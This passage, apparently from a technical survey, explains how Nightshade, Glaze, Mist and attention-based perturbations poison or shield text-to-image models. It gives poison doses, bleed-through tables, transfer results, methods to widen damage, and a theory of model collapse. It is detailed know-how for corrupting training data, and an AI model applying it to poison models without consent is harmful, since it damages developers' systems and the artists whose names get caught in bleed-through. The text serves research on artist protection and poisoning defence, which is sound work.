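Before designing Nightshade, Shan and colleagues tried to poison general models with Glaze. A successful attack required about 800 pictures, roughly as many as simply pairing cat pictures with dog captions, while Nightshade needed about 100.

They attribute the difference to how training examples combine. Every example pushes the model's weights in some direction. Ordinary dog pictures vary in pose, background and caption, so their pushes partly cancel. As with the toy extractor, one hundred pushes of length 1 in the same direction add up to a length of 100, while one hundred in unrelated directions typically add up to about 10.

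Nightshade makes its poison samples push the model in more similar directions by using captions that focus on the poisoned concept and by keeping to a single destination concept. A generator produces its anchor images from only a bare prompt, so they should be close to such a model's typical cat, whereas photographs of cats from the web would vary more.

Glaze uses a different anchor for each picture, and each anchor keeps the subject and layout of the original artwork. This works when a mimic trains on a small set of cloaked pictures by one artist. In a large dataset, the effects of such varied examples probably cancel each other too much to outweigh the clean ones. The figures are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it, because Nightshade also changes how captions are chosen.

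### Attacking the encoder or the denoiser

Glaze and Nightshade compute their changes using only the image encoder. Another approach also involves the denoiser. A method called AdvDM looks for a perturbation that makes the denoiser predict the added noise as badly as possible. Liang and Wu (2023), in *Mist*, combined this with an encoder attack by maximising

w · (average of ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t)‖²) − ‖E(x + δ) − E(y)‖

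The first term is the denoiser's usual training error on the perturbed picture, averaged over random noise and step numbers. In the second term, E is the image encoder and y is a target image, so a higher value means the picture's latent is closer to the target's. The weight w is 10,000 by default. Mist caps the change to each pixel value at 17/255 instead of using an LPIPS budget, and it takes 100 steps of at most 1/255.

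Martin and colleagues describe Mist as an attack on the denoising process, which fits AdvDM but describes only half of Mist's default method. Some of the confusion may come from the names, since Martin and colleagues cite the AdvDM paper for Mist, as do Shan and colleagues.

Liang and Wu tested the two terms separately and together on Van Gogh paintings. They used textual inversion, which leaves the model unchanged, and DreamBooth, which retrains the generator on a few pictures. The scores below are from FID, which compares two sets of pictures using features from an image classifier. A higher score here means the generated pictures look less like the paintings.

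| Part attacked | Textual inversion | DreamBooth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 238 | 274 |
| Image encoder | 419 | 393 |
| Denoiser | 466 | 376 |
| Both, default weight | 371 | 445 |

Attacking the denoiser's error worked best against textual inversion, which generates pictures with the same denoiser the attacker used to design the perturbation. Against DreamBooth, which changes the denoiser's weights but not the image encoder's, attacking the encoder worked better than attacking the denoiser. Small differences in the table mean little because each score comes from only 50 generated pictures, and FID is unreliable on such small samples.

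Mist is designed to spoil the mimic's pictures, not replace their subject, so the target image y doesn't need to show a meaningful concept. In DreamBooth tests of the encoder term, a plain black target was the weakest, with an FID of 326, and a photograph of a building was the strongest, with 498. A repeated pattern of the word "MIST" scored 393 but was the most robust to cropping and resizing.

### Evidence that the encoder is the weak point

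An attack may disrupt a different part of the model from the one its objective targets. In *Toward effective protection against diffusion based mimicry through score distillation*, Xue, Liang and colleagues (2023) examined AdvDM, Mist and PhotoGuard, a tool that moves a picture's latent towards that of a target image. They concluded that even attacks on the denoiser's error work mainly by disturbing the image encoder.

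Measured on the same scale, the largest change in the latent could be ten times the largest change in the pixels. The team then decoded the perturbed latents without using the denoiser. The decoded images already had the blur, odd colours or target pattern seen in edits of the protected image. Finally, the team skipped the encoder and perturbed the latents directly, with a cap almost ten times the usual one for pixels. The denoiser still predicted the noise reasonably well.

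A faster version of AdvDM supports the same conclusion. Calculating how a pixel affects the denoiser's error normally means multiplying three quantities: the error, the sensitivity of the denoiser's output to the latent, and the sensitivity of the latent to the pixel. Xue and colleagues left out the second. This cut memory use from about 16 to 8 gigabytes and the time per picture from 65 to 30 seconds, yet in the mildest editing test the FID score fell only from 252 to 243. The denoiser's sensitivity therefore contributed very little to the attack.

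They also found that making the denoiser's error *smaller* could protect a picture, because the edited versions came out blurred. This fits better with the idea that any large movement of the latent causes damage than with the idea that protection depends on confusing the denoiser.

Most of these tests involved editing a picture with a fixed model. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) reports a similar pattern for DreamBooth training. When the researchers attacked the latents directly and trained on them, the attack was much weaker than one that could exploit the encoder. They describe these experiments as small-scale.

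Another test of the idea uses models with no image encoder. In *Pixel is a Barrier*, Xue and Chen (2024) compared latent diffusion models with pixel-based models, which remove noise directly from the pixels. They attacked the denoiser's error in each and measured how much the edited pictures deteriorated. With perturbations capped at 16/255, FID rose by 181 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, but by no more than 2 for the two stages they tested of DeepFloyd, a pixel-based model.

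DeepFloyd differs from Stable Diffusion in many other ways, so a more useful comparison is between two models trained on the same ImageNet pictures. FID rose by 89 for the latent model, DiT, and by 1 for the pixel-based model, Guided Diffusion. Because DiT's denoiser is a transformer, its result also suggests that the weakness isn't specific to the U-Net. Xue and Chen argue that pixel-based models resist the perturbation because their denoiser receives it at its original small size, mixed with random noise that the denoiser was trained to handle.

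Nightshade's results on DeepFloyd are hard to reconcile with this account. Shan and colleagues report that their poisoned pictures corrupted DeepFloyd about as effectively as they corrupted SDXL, even when the pictures were designed on SDXL. But DeepFloyd has no image encoder that could turn a slightly altered dog into something like a cat, so a weak encoder cannot explain how the poison worked on it. It is also unclear what F would be for DeepFloyd, since F is defined only as the generator's "image feature extractor". These results don't directly contradict Xue and Chen's, because Xue and Chen edited pictures with a fixed model, whereas Shan and colleagues continued the model's training. A model might pick up a faint pattern over many training steps even if that pattern has no effect during a single edit.

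### Newer designs for image editors

Much of the design work in 2025 and 2026 concerns editors that need no retraining, such as FLUX.1 Kontext, which edits a reference picture according to a user's instruction. Perturbations for these editors have no destination concept, because they protect a picture when someone tries to edit it rather than poison a training set.

The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes several such tools. DCT-Shield places its changes in the frequency coefficients that JPEG files use, to help them survive compression. Flux-Guard protects faces in FLUX-style editors by both changing the latent and controlling the path from noise to picture. GuardDoor builds the protection into the provider's image encoder, so it works only if the provider cooperates.

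Two other designs act on attention. In these editors, the transformer jointly processes tokens for the instruction, the reference picture and the *canvas* (the picture being generated). Each canvas token divides a fixed total of attention among these three groups.

In *DeContext as Defense*, Shen, Cui and Yang (2025) first tried to increase the model's overall training error, much as AdvDM does. On FLUX.1 Kontext this produced slight blur and strange lighting, but the person's face remained clear. They then blocked the canvas tokens' attention to the reference inside the running model, and the output followed the text alone.

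DeContext tries for the same effect by changing only the reference picture's pixels. It searches for a perturbation that lowers the average share of attention going to the reference. The optimisation runs for 800 steps, each with one of 60 editing instructions and fresh random noise, so that the protection doesn't depend on guessing the instruction. It concentrates on the early stages of generation and the early-to-middle layers, where the reference has the most influence. In tests on face photographs, the perturbation reduced accuracy at recognising the person in the edited pictures by more than 70%.

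In *Copying As Defense*, Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026) argue for the opposite approach, increasing attention to the reference. Reducing it shifts attention to the instruction and the canvas, which the model needs to carry out the edit. They therefore forced all of the canvas tokens' attention onto the reference in a few early layers, and the editor reproduced the reference instead of editing it. Given a completely black reference, the editor returned a black picture. When they blocked attention to the reference instead, it could still draw what the instruction described.

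They also found that when a person fills little of the picture, an optimiser could lower the whole-image average mainly by changing how the model used the background. FLUX.1 Kontext represents a 512 × 512 image with 1,024 tokens. In one close-up portrait, 944 of them mostly covered the person. In a full-body photograph only 322 did, and just 49 covered the face.

The Copying-as-Defense method minimises the average of (1 − m)², where m is the share of attention that a canvas token gives to the reference. Squaring gives the most weight to the tokens furthest from full attention. The objective uses only early layers, so the program can skip the rest of the model, and each step runs 1.8 to 2 times as fast as in comparable methods. In tests on the editors FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, edits succeeded 81.4% of the time on unprotected pictures, 43.0% on pictures protected with DeContext, and 24.0%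 on pictures protected with Copying-as-Defense.

DeContext was the strongest of the older methods on average, ahead of an encoder attack that moved the picture's latent towards that of a plain grey image. So for these editors, moving the latent towards an arbitrary target is less effective than moving it in a way that disrupts attention. The perturbation still has to pass through the image encoder, so the result does not rule out the encoder as the weak point.

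The gap between 43.0% and 24.0% partly reflects different aims. Shen and colleagues wanted the editor to produce a realistic picture of somebody else, while Abdel Magid and colleagues wanted to stop it from carrying out the edit at all. A successful edit showing a stranger may be good enough for someone worried about fake pictures of themselves. DeContext is less reliable at this for full-body photographs, where Abdel Magid and colleagues show edits of the protected person still succeeding.

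## Training experiments on how far the damage spreads

Feature distances can guide the making of a poisoned picture, but measuring how much harm such pictures do, and to which concepts, requires training a model on them. Shan and colleagues ran the founding experiments for *Nightshade*, released in 2023 and published in 2024. They trained a generator on pictures that poisoned a concept, then tested that concept and others the pictures had not targeted. They call damage to the untargeted concepts *bleed-through*.

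### Four models and 121 concepts

A developer might take in poisoned pictures when training a new model from scratch or when updating a finished model with newly collected pictures. For the first case, the team trained LD-CC, a latent diffusion model, on 1 million captioned pictures from a public dataset called Conceptual Captions. For the second, they continued the training of Stable Diffusion 2, SDXL and DeepFloyd, each of which had already learned from hundreds of millions of pictures.

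The size of the update is unclear. The main text of *Nightshade* gives 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, while the appendix gives 50,000. The difference affects what share of the training data was poisoned.

The 121 targets were 91 everyday objects from MSCOCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and 30 art styles such as cubism and anime. To test a target, the team gave the trained model a plain prompt such as "a photo of a dog" and generated 1,000 pictures from different random seeds.

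### How the team scored the pictures

A CLIP classifier labelled each picture as one of the 91 objects or, if the prompt named a style, as one of the 30 styles. The attack success rate is the share of pictures whose label differs from the concept in the prompt. Clean models score below 8%, so a success rate of 10% could reflect almost no effect from the attack.

The team also recruited 185 people through Prolific, an online service for finding study participants. Each person rated how accurately the prompt described each of 20 pictures, on a five-point scale. The attack counted as successful if a picture received either of the two lowest ratings. There were at most 3,700 ratings, or fewer than eight for each combination of model and concept, even before dividing them by the amount of poison. The human scores are therefore a useful check on the classifier's averages but provide little evidence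 about individual concepts.

Both measures record whether the model has lost the poisoned concept, and neither requires the destination concept to appear. When the prompt asks for a dog, a perfect cat, a blurred animal or a grey smear can each count as a success. A high success rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model has learned to draw cats for dogs, though an artist who wants to discourage the use of scraped pictures may not mind which result occurs.

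### How many poisoned pictures it takes

The crude attack of putting false captions on unaltered pictures took between 500 and 1,000 pictures to corrupt a concept. Sample pictures in the lead author's dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (Shan, 2025), show the effect on SDXL clearly at 1,000 mislabelled pictures but not at 500.

Nightshade needed about 100 poisoned pictures. With 100 in the update, SDXL failed on the poisoned concept 85% of the time. The failure rate rose to 96% with 200 pictures and 97% with 300. More elaborate prompts didn't help much. The attack still succeeded about 90% of the time when the team asked for the dog in a rainforest, from behind, in a different colour or in a painter's style.

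The 100 poisoned pictures are more fairly compared with the clean pictures of dogs in the same update, which were probably few, than with the hundreds of millions of pictures SDXL had already seen. The survey of LAION-Aesthetic found an average of 986,000 related pictures per concept among 600 million, or about 0.16%. If the update had the same mix, 100,000 clean pairs would include about 160 pictures related to a typical target, and 50,000 would include about 80. The poisoned pictures would then make up between 38% and 55% of the update's training pairs for that concept.

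This arithmetic is rough, and the result still matters because developers do update finished models on small datasets. The experiments show that a short stretch of recent training can override a great deal of earlier training. But they don't show that 100 pictures could corrupt a concept in a new model trained on the full 600 million.

LD-CC comes closer to that case, but on a much smaller scale. Its target concepts had an average of 2,260 related clean pictures, so 100 poisoned ones made up about 4% of the total. Keeping the same ratio for a concept with 986,000 clean pictures would take more than 43,000 poisoned ones. It is still unclear whether the ratio or the absolute number matters more, but the number can't be all that matters, because LD-CC generally needed more poisoned pictures to reach 90% success on concepts with more related clean ones.

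A later experiment from the same laboratory also suggests that the ratio matters. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) attacked the vision-language models that developers use to caption images automatically. For example, they altered a picture of a statue until the captioning model described a cat. A generator trained on the picture and its false caption learns the wrong meaning of "cat", as it would from an ordinary mislabelled picture.

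They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 12,500 pairs and attacked 25 concepts at once. The highest dose was 125 poisoned pictures per concept, or a quarter of the training set in total. The success rates below are averages across the targeted concepts.

| Poisoned pictures per concept | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 25 | 58% |
| 50 | 82% |
| 75 | 87% |
| 100 | 89% |
| 125 | 95% |

For comparison, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues also trained on unaltered pictures whose captions they had changed by hand. With 125 of these per concept, SDXL failed 93% of the time. The Nightshade experiments used the same model and type of attack but far more mislabelled pictures, 500 to 1,000. The most likely reason for the difference is that Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues used a training set between a quarter and an eighth the size of the Nightshade update. Picture selection may also have helped, since they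 kept only pictures that CLIP matched to their concept with more than 99% confidence.

The same comparison is relevant to why Nightshade's pictures are so potent. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, perturbed pictures did more damage than unaltered pictures with equally false captions (95% against 85%). Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that perturbed pictures cause larger training errors and therefore change the weights more. If so, some of Nightshade's advantage over plain mislabelling might come from the mere presence of a perturbation rather than the features it imitates. But the gap almost disappeared on SDXL (94% against 93%), and on FLUX the unaltered pictures did slightly more damage (100% against 99%).

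In all of these experiments, the poisoned pictures went directly into training. A developer who screens pictures first may remove many of them, since the University of Cambridge reports that a detector called LightShed identified Nightshade pictures with 99.98% accuracy.

### What happens to neighbouring concepts

To measure bleed-through, Shan and colleagues poisoned SDXL and tested 2,000 concepts, grouped by L2 distance from the poisoned concept in the text encoder's embedding space. The table gives the average success rate in each group for three amounts of poison.

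| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | 100 poisoned pictures | 200 poisoned pictures | 300 poisoned pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 96% | 97% |
| Above 0, up to 3.0 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| Above 3.0, up to 6.0 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| Above 6.0, up to 9.0 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Above 9.0 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

With 200 poisoned pictures, the attack damages the target's nearest neighbours almost as much as the target. If someone poisons "dog", the model also tends to get "puppy" wrong. The attack succeeds less often as distance from the target grows, and beyond a distance of 9.0, a clean model's ordinary errors could explain the remaining successes. On average, then, the map of words made before the attack predicts well which concepts the attack will damage.

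The percentages make the damage look concentrated near the target, but there are many more concepts farther out. One way to add it up is to subtract the 5% background from each success rate and multiply by the number of concepts in that group. For 200 poisoned pictures:

- up to 3.0: 5 × (94% − 5%) ≈ 4.5
- from 3.0 to 6.0: 13 × (79% − 5%) ≈ 9.6
- from 6.0 to 9.0: 52 × (36% − 5%) ≈ 16.1

One "concept-equivalent" is the loss of one concept in every picture, or of two concepts in half their pictures. The 18 nearer neighbours account for about 14 concept-equivalents, the ring from 6.0 to 9.0 for about 16, and the target for less than one. So more than half of the damage to untargeted concepts falls on words that only moderately resemble the target. These totals are calculated from published averages, not measured by Shan and colleagues.

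By the same calculation, adding more poisoned pictures mainly increases the damage to more distant concepts. Going from 100 to 300 pictures raises the total for the nearer neighbours only from about 12 to 15, because they are already close to complete failure, while the total for the outer ring rises from about 9 to 26.

The attack's success rate on the remaining 1,929 concepts rises from 5% to 6% with 300 poisoned pictures. Rounding or chance might explain this, but a real increase of one percentage point would be equivalent to fully damaging about 19 concepts, which is more than all the damage to the nearer neighbours. A classifier that makes ordinary errors 5% of the time is poorly suited to detecting such a small change, so the table can't rule out slight damage throughout the model.

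The same 5% background may be too low for the nearest neighbours. A classifier will make more mistakes telling "puppy" from "dog" than telling "puppy" from "bridge", even on pictures from a clean model. If the list of labels included near-synonyms, some of the apparent damage within 3.0 was there before the attack. Testing a clean SDXL group by group would settle this. The problem should be smaller between 6.0 and 9.0, where the concepts are less alike.

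### Damage that text distance fails to predict

Damage can also spread between concepts that the text encoder doesn't place close together, which the averages don't show. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art" in SDXL, they also damaged the distant concept "dragon" and the prompt "a painting by Michael Whelan", which names a well-known fantasy artist but neither the genre nor anything close to it. A prompt for Van Gogh's style still worked normally.

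The team tested this more broadly by poisoning art styles and then using prompts that named only artists associated with them. The attack succeeded on between 77% and 99% of the pictures generated from these prompts. If the distance table applied to these names, rates that high would mean the names were within about 6.0 of the style. The generator must have learned the connection from pictures instead, because an artist's name appears in the captions of works in that artist's style. When poisoned pictures change what the model draws for the style, prompts with the artist's name stop producing that style too.

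Artists who use Nightshade therefore can't control the damage by choosing their words carefully. An illustrator who poisons "fantasy art" to protest against AI training could also spoil images prompted with a colleague's name. The colleague may welcome this because fewer people could then imitate her style, or object because she never agreed to it. An auditor who tests only the words nearest to a poisoned concept would miss some of the prompts most worth testing.

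Wu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*, independently found that side effects increase with similarity to the targeted concept, using images to measure similarity. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on 20 versions of a hateful meme, each captioned "a photo of a cat". The prompt "a photo of a dog" then also produced images resembling the meme, as did prompts for a truck and an airplane.

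To measure how similar two concepts were in the model, Wu, Yu and colleagues generated 100 pictures of each with the clean model. They embedded the pictures with the image encoder of BLIP, a model that matches images with text, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. They used the same encoder to measure side effects, by comparing the poisoned model's pictures for each prompt with the original meme. Side effects were weaker for concepts less similar to the poisoned one, whether that was "cat" or "dog". Even cats and trucks had a similarity of about 60%, which they give as the reason no concept escaped side effects.

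A measure based on pictures could in principle detect a link between "fantasy art" and "dragon" that the text encoder misses. But each comparison covers only three untargeted concepts, so the trend depends on the order of very few points. The score also doesn't account for how much ordinary pictures of trucks or dogs already resembled the meme.

The set-up also makes the damage more likely to spread widely. The model was fine-tuned on the memes alone for 40 passes, with no clean pictures to preserve its concept of a truck. Every prompt also began with "a photo of a", so the model may have linked the meme partly to those words, which would affect trucks and dogs alike. This could explain why "truck" was damaged in this experiment, while the average concept far from the target in *Nightshade* barely changed. In both studies, more closely related concepts were damaged more, but only *Nightshade*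 gives a useful idea of how far the damage reaches in a model that is also learning from clean data.

### Widening the spread on purpose

An attacker may want the damage to spread. The standard Nightshade procedure picks captions that contain the poisoned concept's name, but Shan and colleagues also tried picking the captions closest to the concept in the text encoder's space, whether or not they name it. The 5,000 closest captions for "dog" might include some about puppies or wolves. The rest of the procedure stays the same, so the pictures for all these captions move towards a single destination concept.

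This increased bleed-through by 11% in some cases and lowered success on the original concept by less than 1%. The gain is modest, perhaps because the closest concepts had little room to get worse. With 200 poisoned pictures, the standard attack already reached 94% within a distance of 3.0. Captions from the 6.0 to 9.0 range would leave more room for improvement, but might also weaken the consistency that makes each poisoned picture effective.

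The modified attack also makes bleed-through harder to attribute to the model. If some of the poisoned captions mention wolves, damage to "wolf" no longer shows that the model generalised from dogs, because the attacker poisoned "wolf" directly. Only the standard attack, whose captions all name the same concept, can test whether the generator spreads the damage. Even in the standard attack, a caption could mention a neighbouring concept by chance, such as "a dog and a wolf in the snow".

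### Several attacks on one model

Attacks on different concepts can work in the same model. Shan and colleagues used 100 poisoned pictures per concept to make a model produce cats for "dog" and impressionism for "fantasy art". When a prompt combined a dog with fantasy art, the model produced a cat in an impressionist style. Artists who poison different concepts therefore don't need to coordinate to damage the same model.

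The outcome changes when there are hundreds of attacks. The team chose nouns at random from the training data, injected 100 poisoned pictures for each into the data for SDXL's update, and measured the model's overall quality with two metrics. The CLIP alignment score measures how well pictures fit their prompts (higher is better), and FID here compares the generated pictures with real ones (lower is better). For comparison, the table includes AttnGAN, an image generator from 2017, and a program that outputs only random noise.

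| Model | Poisoned concepts | Alignment score | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean SDXL | 0 | 0.33 | 15.0 |
| Poisoned SDXL | 100 | 0.27 | 28.5 |
| Poisoned SDXL | 250 | 0.24 | 39.6 |
| Poisoned SDXL | 500 | 0.21 | 47.4 |
| AttnGAN (2017) | – | 0.26 | 35.5 |
| Random noise | – | 0.20 | 49.4 |

With 250 poisoned concepts, SDXL does worse on both measures than a system several years older. The team also looked at pictures for "a person", "a painting" and "a seashell", which no attack had targeted. These were noticeably worse with 250 poisoned concepts and looked like random noise with 500 or more. "Seashell" is the isolated word from the team's map of common nouns, so bleed-through from a single attack should hardly reach it.

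SDXL eventually collapses, but it declines gradually as more concepts are poisoned. With 100 poisoned concepts, it has moved 46% of the way from the clean model to random noise by alignment score, and 39% by FID. With 250 it has moved about 70% of the way on both measures, and with 500 more than 90%. The scores don't worsen suddenly at 250, though that is the point where the pictures in the demonstration became visibly poor and the scores were worse than AttnGAN's.

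The share of poisoned data was also very large. Poisoning 250 concepts with 100 pictures each takes 25,000 pictures, which is 20% of the training data if the update contained 100,000 clean pairs and 33% if it contained 50,000. At 500 concepts, the shares rise to 33% and 50%. An update in which a third of the pictures had misleading features would be expected to damage a model, whichever concepts they showed. A useful control would spread the same number of perturbed pictures over far fewer concepts, to separate the effect of attacking many concepts from the effect of so much bad data.

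LD-CC is some evidence that the dose doesn't explain everything. It reached a similar state with 500 poisoned concepts. If each again had 100 poisoned pictures, they made up only about 5% of the training data. However, LD-CC is a small model trained from scratch, so it may be more fragile than SDXL.

Overlapping bleed-through could also cause much of the damage. By the earlier arithmetic, a single attack with 100 poisoned pictures does damage equivalent to losing about 21 concepts, including the target. If the effects of 250 such attacks simply added up, the total would exceed 5,000 concepts, more than twice the 2,000 in the bleed-through test. Many of the losses would fall on the same concepts, but there would still be enough to affect most of the vocabulary. Damage to an isolated word such as "seashell" is harder to explain this way. Shan and colleagues reproduced the collapse under various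 conditions and said they did not fully understand its cause. According to a later theory, it results from the way cross-attention matches words with parts of a picture.

### Signs of the change inside the model

Shan and colleagues also compared cross-attention maps from clean and poisoned models. In a clean model, the map for "hat" had a hat-shaped bright area. After an attack that turned "hat" into "banana", the bright area was banana-shaped, and the one for "handbag" was fork-shaped.

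In the maps, "hat" still has a definite place in the picture, but the model now draws a banana there. This makes it unlikely that the model merely draws worse hats or ignores the word. The maps are useful because neither the classifier nor the raters had to identify the concept that replaced the original. However, the team showed only two objects, and a map for "hat" would naturally follow the banana if it was the only object in the picture. The maps therefore don't show which part of the network changed, or whether changing the attention back would restore the hat.

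Similar maps for untargeted words would show more about bleed-through. If the map for "cap" also took the shape of a banana after an attack on "hat", the false meaning would have spread to "cap". If the map became faint or scattered, the model would have lost the meaning of "cap" without learning the false one. The success rate counts both outcomes the same way.

### Poison designed on a different model

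Artists don't usually know which generator will train on their pictures, so Nightshade is useful in practice only if its effect transfers between models. The team designed poisoned pictures on each of the four models and used them to train each of the others. Success rates ranged from 72%, for pictures designed on the small LD-CC model and used against SDXL, to 90%. Pictures designed on SDXL worked best, with success rates of 88% to 90% against the other three models. Shan and colleagues think that stronger models extract more general features, which other models are more likely to share.

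Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, a group that also includes Shan, write instead that pictures poisoned by this kind of method for one model will probably have little effect on others, because the attacker has to know the target model's feature space. They state this as background to their own method and don't test it, so the measurements in *Nightshade* are better evidence.

However, those measurements cover a narrow range of models. LD-CC and the two Stable Diffusion models all compress pictures with similar image encoders, so a perturbation that moves features in one has a fair chance of doing so in another. DeepFloyd has no such encoder, so it provides the strongest evidence for transfer. Since then, developers have changed the text encoder, the denoiser and, in FLUX.2, the image encoder.

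### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the bleed-through or collapse experiments on models released in 2025 or 2026. The Nightshade chapter of Shan's August 2025 dissertation names the same four models as the original paper. That December, Martin and colleagues described how poisoning "dog" can also damage "wolf" and "puppy", but the evidence they cited was the original evaluation. The table of distances therefore rests on one team's work with SDXL, a 2023 model.

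FLUX, from 2024, is the most recent model that Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues tested. It failed on the poisoned concepts 99% of the time, more often than SDXL or Stable Diffusion 2.1, so its transformer offered no protection. They also trained the older Stable Diffusion 1.5 from scratch on about 500,000 pairs, with 500 poisoned pictures for each of 25 concepts. Although poison made up only 2.5% of the training set, the model failed on those concepts 97% of the time.

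These results show that false captions can corrupt newer designs, but false captions are an easier test than Nightshade. If a picture shows a statue and its caption describes a cat, any generator that learns from captions will learn something wrong, whatever image encoder it uses. Nightshade has to shift a picture's features while its caption stays correct, and whether that works depends on the encoder. The success rates also cover only the targeted concepts, so they don't measure bleed-through to other concepts.

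Repeating the bleed-through test on FLUX.2 would require new distance rings for its text encoder. A concept's neighbours may also differ, since a language model trained on text about fantasy novels could place "dragon" much closer to "fantasy art" than CLIP does.

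## A theory of why concepts fail together

When Shan and colleagues poisoned hundreds of concepts at once, SDXL also lost concepts that nobody had attacked, and they could not fully say why. Ding, Li and colleagues, a team that overlaps with Shan's, proposed an explanation in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2024). They treat cross-attention training as matching a network of words to a network of pictures, and argue that enough false word-picture pairs make the match too hard to learn.

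### Two graphs and a matching

A graph is a set of points, called vertices, joined by edges that can carry weights. In the text graph, each vertex is the embedding of a piece of text, and the weight of an edge is the similarity between the two embeddings it joins. The image graph is built the same way from image embeddings. A *matching* pairs every text vertex with a vertex in the image graph. It models how cross-attention maps a user's prompt to a visual embedding, which is the basis for the picture.

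The matching should pair each caption with a picture that resembles it, by some rough measure of similarity between text and images. It should also pair similar captions with similar pictures, so if "dog" and "wolf" are similar, their pictures should be too. The training pairs correct the matching where these rough measures of similarity are wrong.

Ding and colleagues measure how hard a training set is to match by its *alignment difficulty*, or AD:

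AD = α · (1/N) Σᵢ D(xᵢ, yᵢ) + (1 − α) · (1/N²) Σᵢ Σₖ |D(xᵢ, xₖ) − D(yᵢ, yₖ)|

There are N training pairs, each with a picture embedding xᵢ and a caption embedding yᵢ, and every distance D lies between 0 and 1. The single sum gives the *feature mismatch*, the average distance between a picture and its own caption. The double sum gives the *structure mismatch*, which compares, for every two pairs, the distance between their pictures with the distance between their captions. The weight α is 0.8 in the main experiments.

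All distances are cosine distances between CLIP embeddings. AD therefore depends only on the training data and not on the generator's own image encoder, which Nightshade's perturbations are designed to mislead.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem says that, for a suitable choice of poisoned data, AD rises with the number of poisoned concepts. Ding and colleagues prove it for a simplified dataset. Every concept has n pictures, and distances are 0 within a concept and 1 between concepts. The attacker replaces m of the n pictures in each of P concepts, always leaving some clean ones, and gives each poisoned concept a different destination. The proof then counts mismatches:

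1. In clean data, every picture fits its caption and all the distances agree, so AD is 0.
2. Each poisoned pair has a distance of 1 between picture and caption. There are mP of them, so the feature mismatch is mP/N.
3. Within a poisoned concept, the m poisoned pictures share a word with the n − m clean ones but show something else. Counting each combination in both orders adds 2m(n − m)/N² to the structure mismatch.
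4. The poisoned pictures also resemble the clean pictures of the destination concept, whose captions use a different word. This adds at least the same amount again.

With the weights included, the total is at least

αmP/N + 4(1 − α)m(n − m)P/N²

and both parts grow in proportion to P.

The proof keeps m fixed, so every extra concept also adds m poisoned pictures. With α at 0.8, the feature part of this total is N/(n − m) times as large as the structure part. For 1,000 concepts with 50 pictures each, where 40 of each concept's pictures are poisoned, the factor is 5,000. Nearly all of the proven growth therefore comes from the rising share of false pairs. If an attacker spread a fixed number of poisoned pictures over more concepts, the feature part wouldn't change and the structure part would rise only slightly. The theorem doesn't show whether the number of concepts matters separately from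 the amount of bad data.

It also does not cover trained models. That a high AD leads to collapse is a conjecture. The idea is that beyond some point the model can't learn all the associations, so it gives each word a weighted average of the pictures tied to it, which may not look like anything. Ding and colleagues say their analysis can't identify the AD at which this happens.

### An example with four concepts

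In the proof, "dog" is as far from "wolf" as from "car", so no concept has near neighbours. A small example with invented distances shows what near neighbours add. "Dog" and "wolf" are 0.2 apart, as are "car" and "truck", and every animal is 1 away from every vehicle. Each word gets one picture, and the pictures are the same distances apart as their words.

Suppose an attacker swaps the pictures for "dog" and "car". The words "dog" and "wolf" are still 0.2 apart, but their pictures are now 1 apart. For four of the six pairs of words, the distance between the words no longer matches the distance between their pictures. The only way to remove these mismatches while keeping both false pairings is to swap the neighbours' pictures too, so that "wolf" gets the truck and "truck" gets the wolf. Training that favours consistent distances would therefore push "wolf" towards trucks, even though nobody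 poisoned "wolf".

Suppose that one artist pairs "dog" with the car picture and another independently pairs "car" with the truck picture. A consistent matching can include either false pairing but not both, because the words "dog" and "car" are 1 apart while the car and truck pictures are only 0.2 apart. Hundreds of attacks with random destinations would create many such contradictions.

The table gives AD for these cases, using the same distances between words and pictures.

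| Pictures for "dog", "wolf", "car", "truck" | Feature mismatch | Structure mismatch | AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog, wolf, car, truck | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| car, wolf, dog, truck | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| car, dog, truck, wolf | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| car, truck, dog, wolf | 1.00 | 0 | 0.80 |

The last row is a problem for AD as a measure of difficulty. Swapping all the animals with all the vehicles creates no contradictions, yet it has the highest score. Training a model from scratch on such data should be about as easy as training it on the correct version. AD makes more sense as a measure of how hard it is to update a trained model, which would have to unlearn a great deal.

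### Tests on trained models

Ding and colleagues updated Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 image-caption pairs from LAION-Aesthetic, with 40 poisoned pictures for each concept under attack. They then generated five pictures for each of 1,000 common nouns. In the table, a picture counts as usable if it passed both a test of visual quality and a CLIP test of how well it fits the prompt. About 90% of a clean model's pictures pass the CLIP test. They ran the experiment once with mislabelled pictures and once with Nightshade's perturbed pictures.

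| Poisoned concepts | Poisoned share of data | AD, mislabelled | Usable, mislabelled | AD, perturbed | Usable, perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.441 | 88% | 0.441 | 88% |
| 100 | 8% | 0.470 | 58% | 0.446 | 66% |
| 250 | 20% | 0.515 | 42% | 0.453 | 55% |
| 500 | 40% | 0.592 | 36% | 0.465 | 47% |

In both versions, AD and the share of poisoned data both rise as quality falls, so these figures can't show that AD is the better explanation. AD also fails to predict quality across the two kinds of poison. Perturbed pictures for 500 concepts gave a slightly lower AD than mislabelled pictures for 100 concepts (0.465 against 0.470), yet the model was worse (47% usable against 58%). This is probably because a perturbation moves a picture much further in the generator's image encoder than in CLIP.

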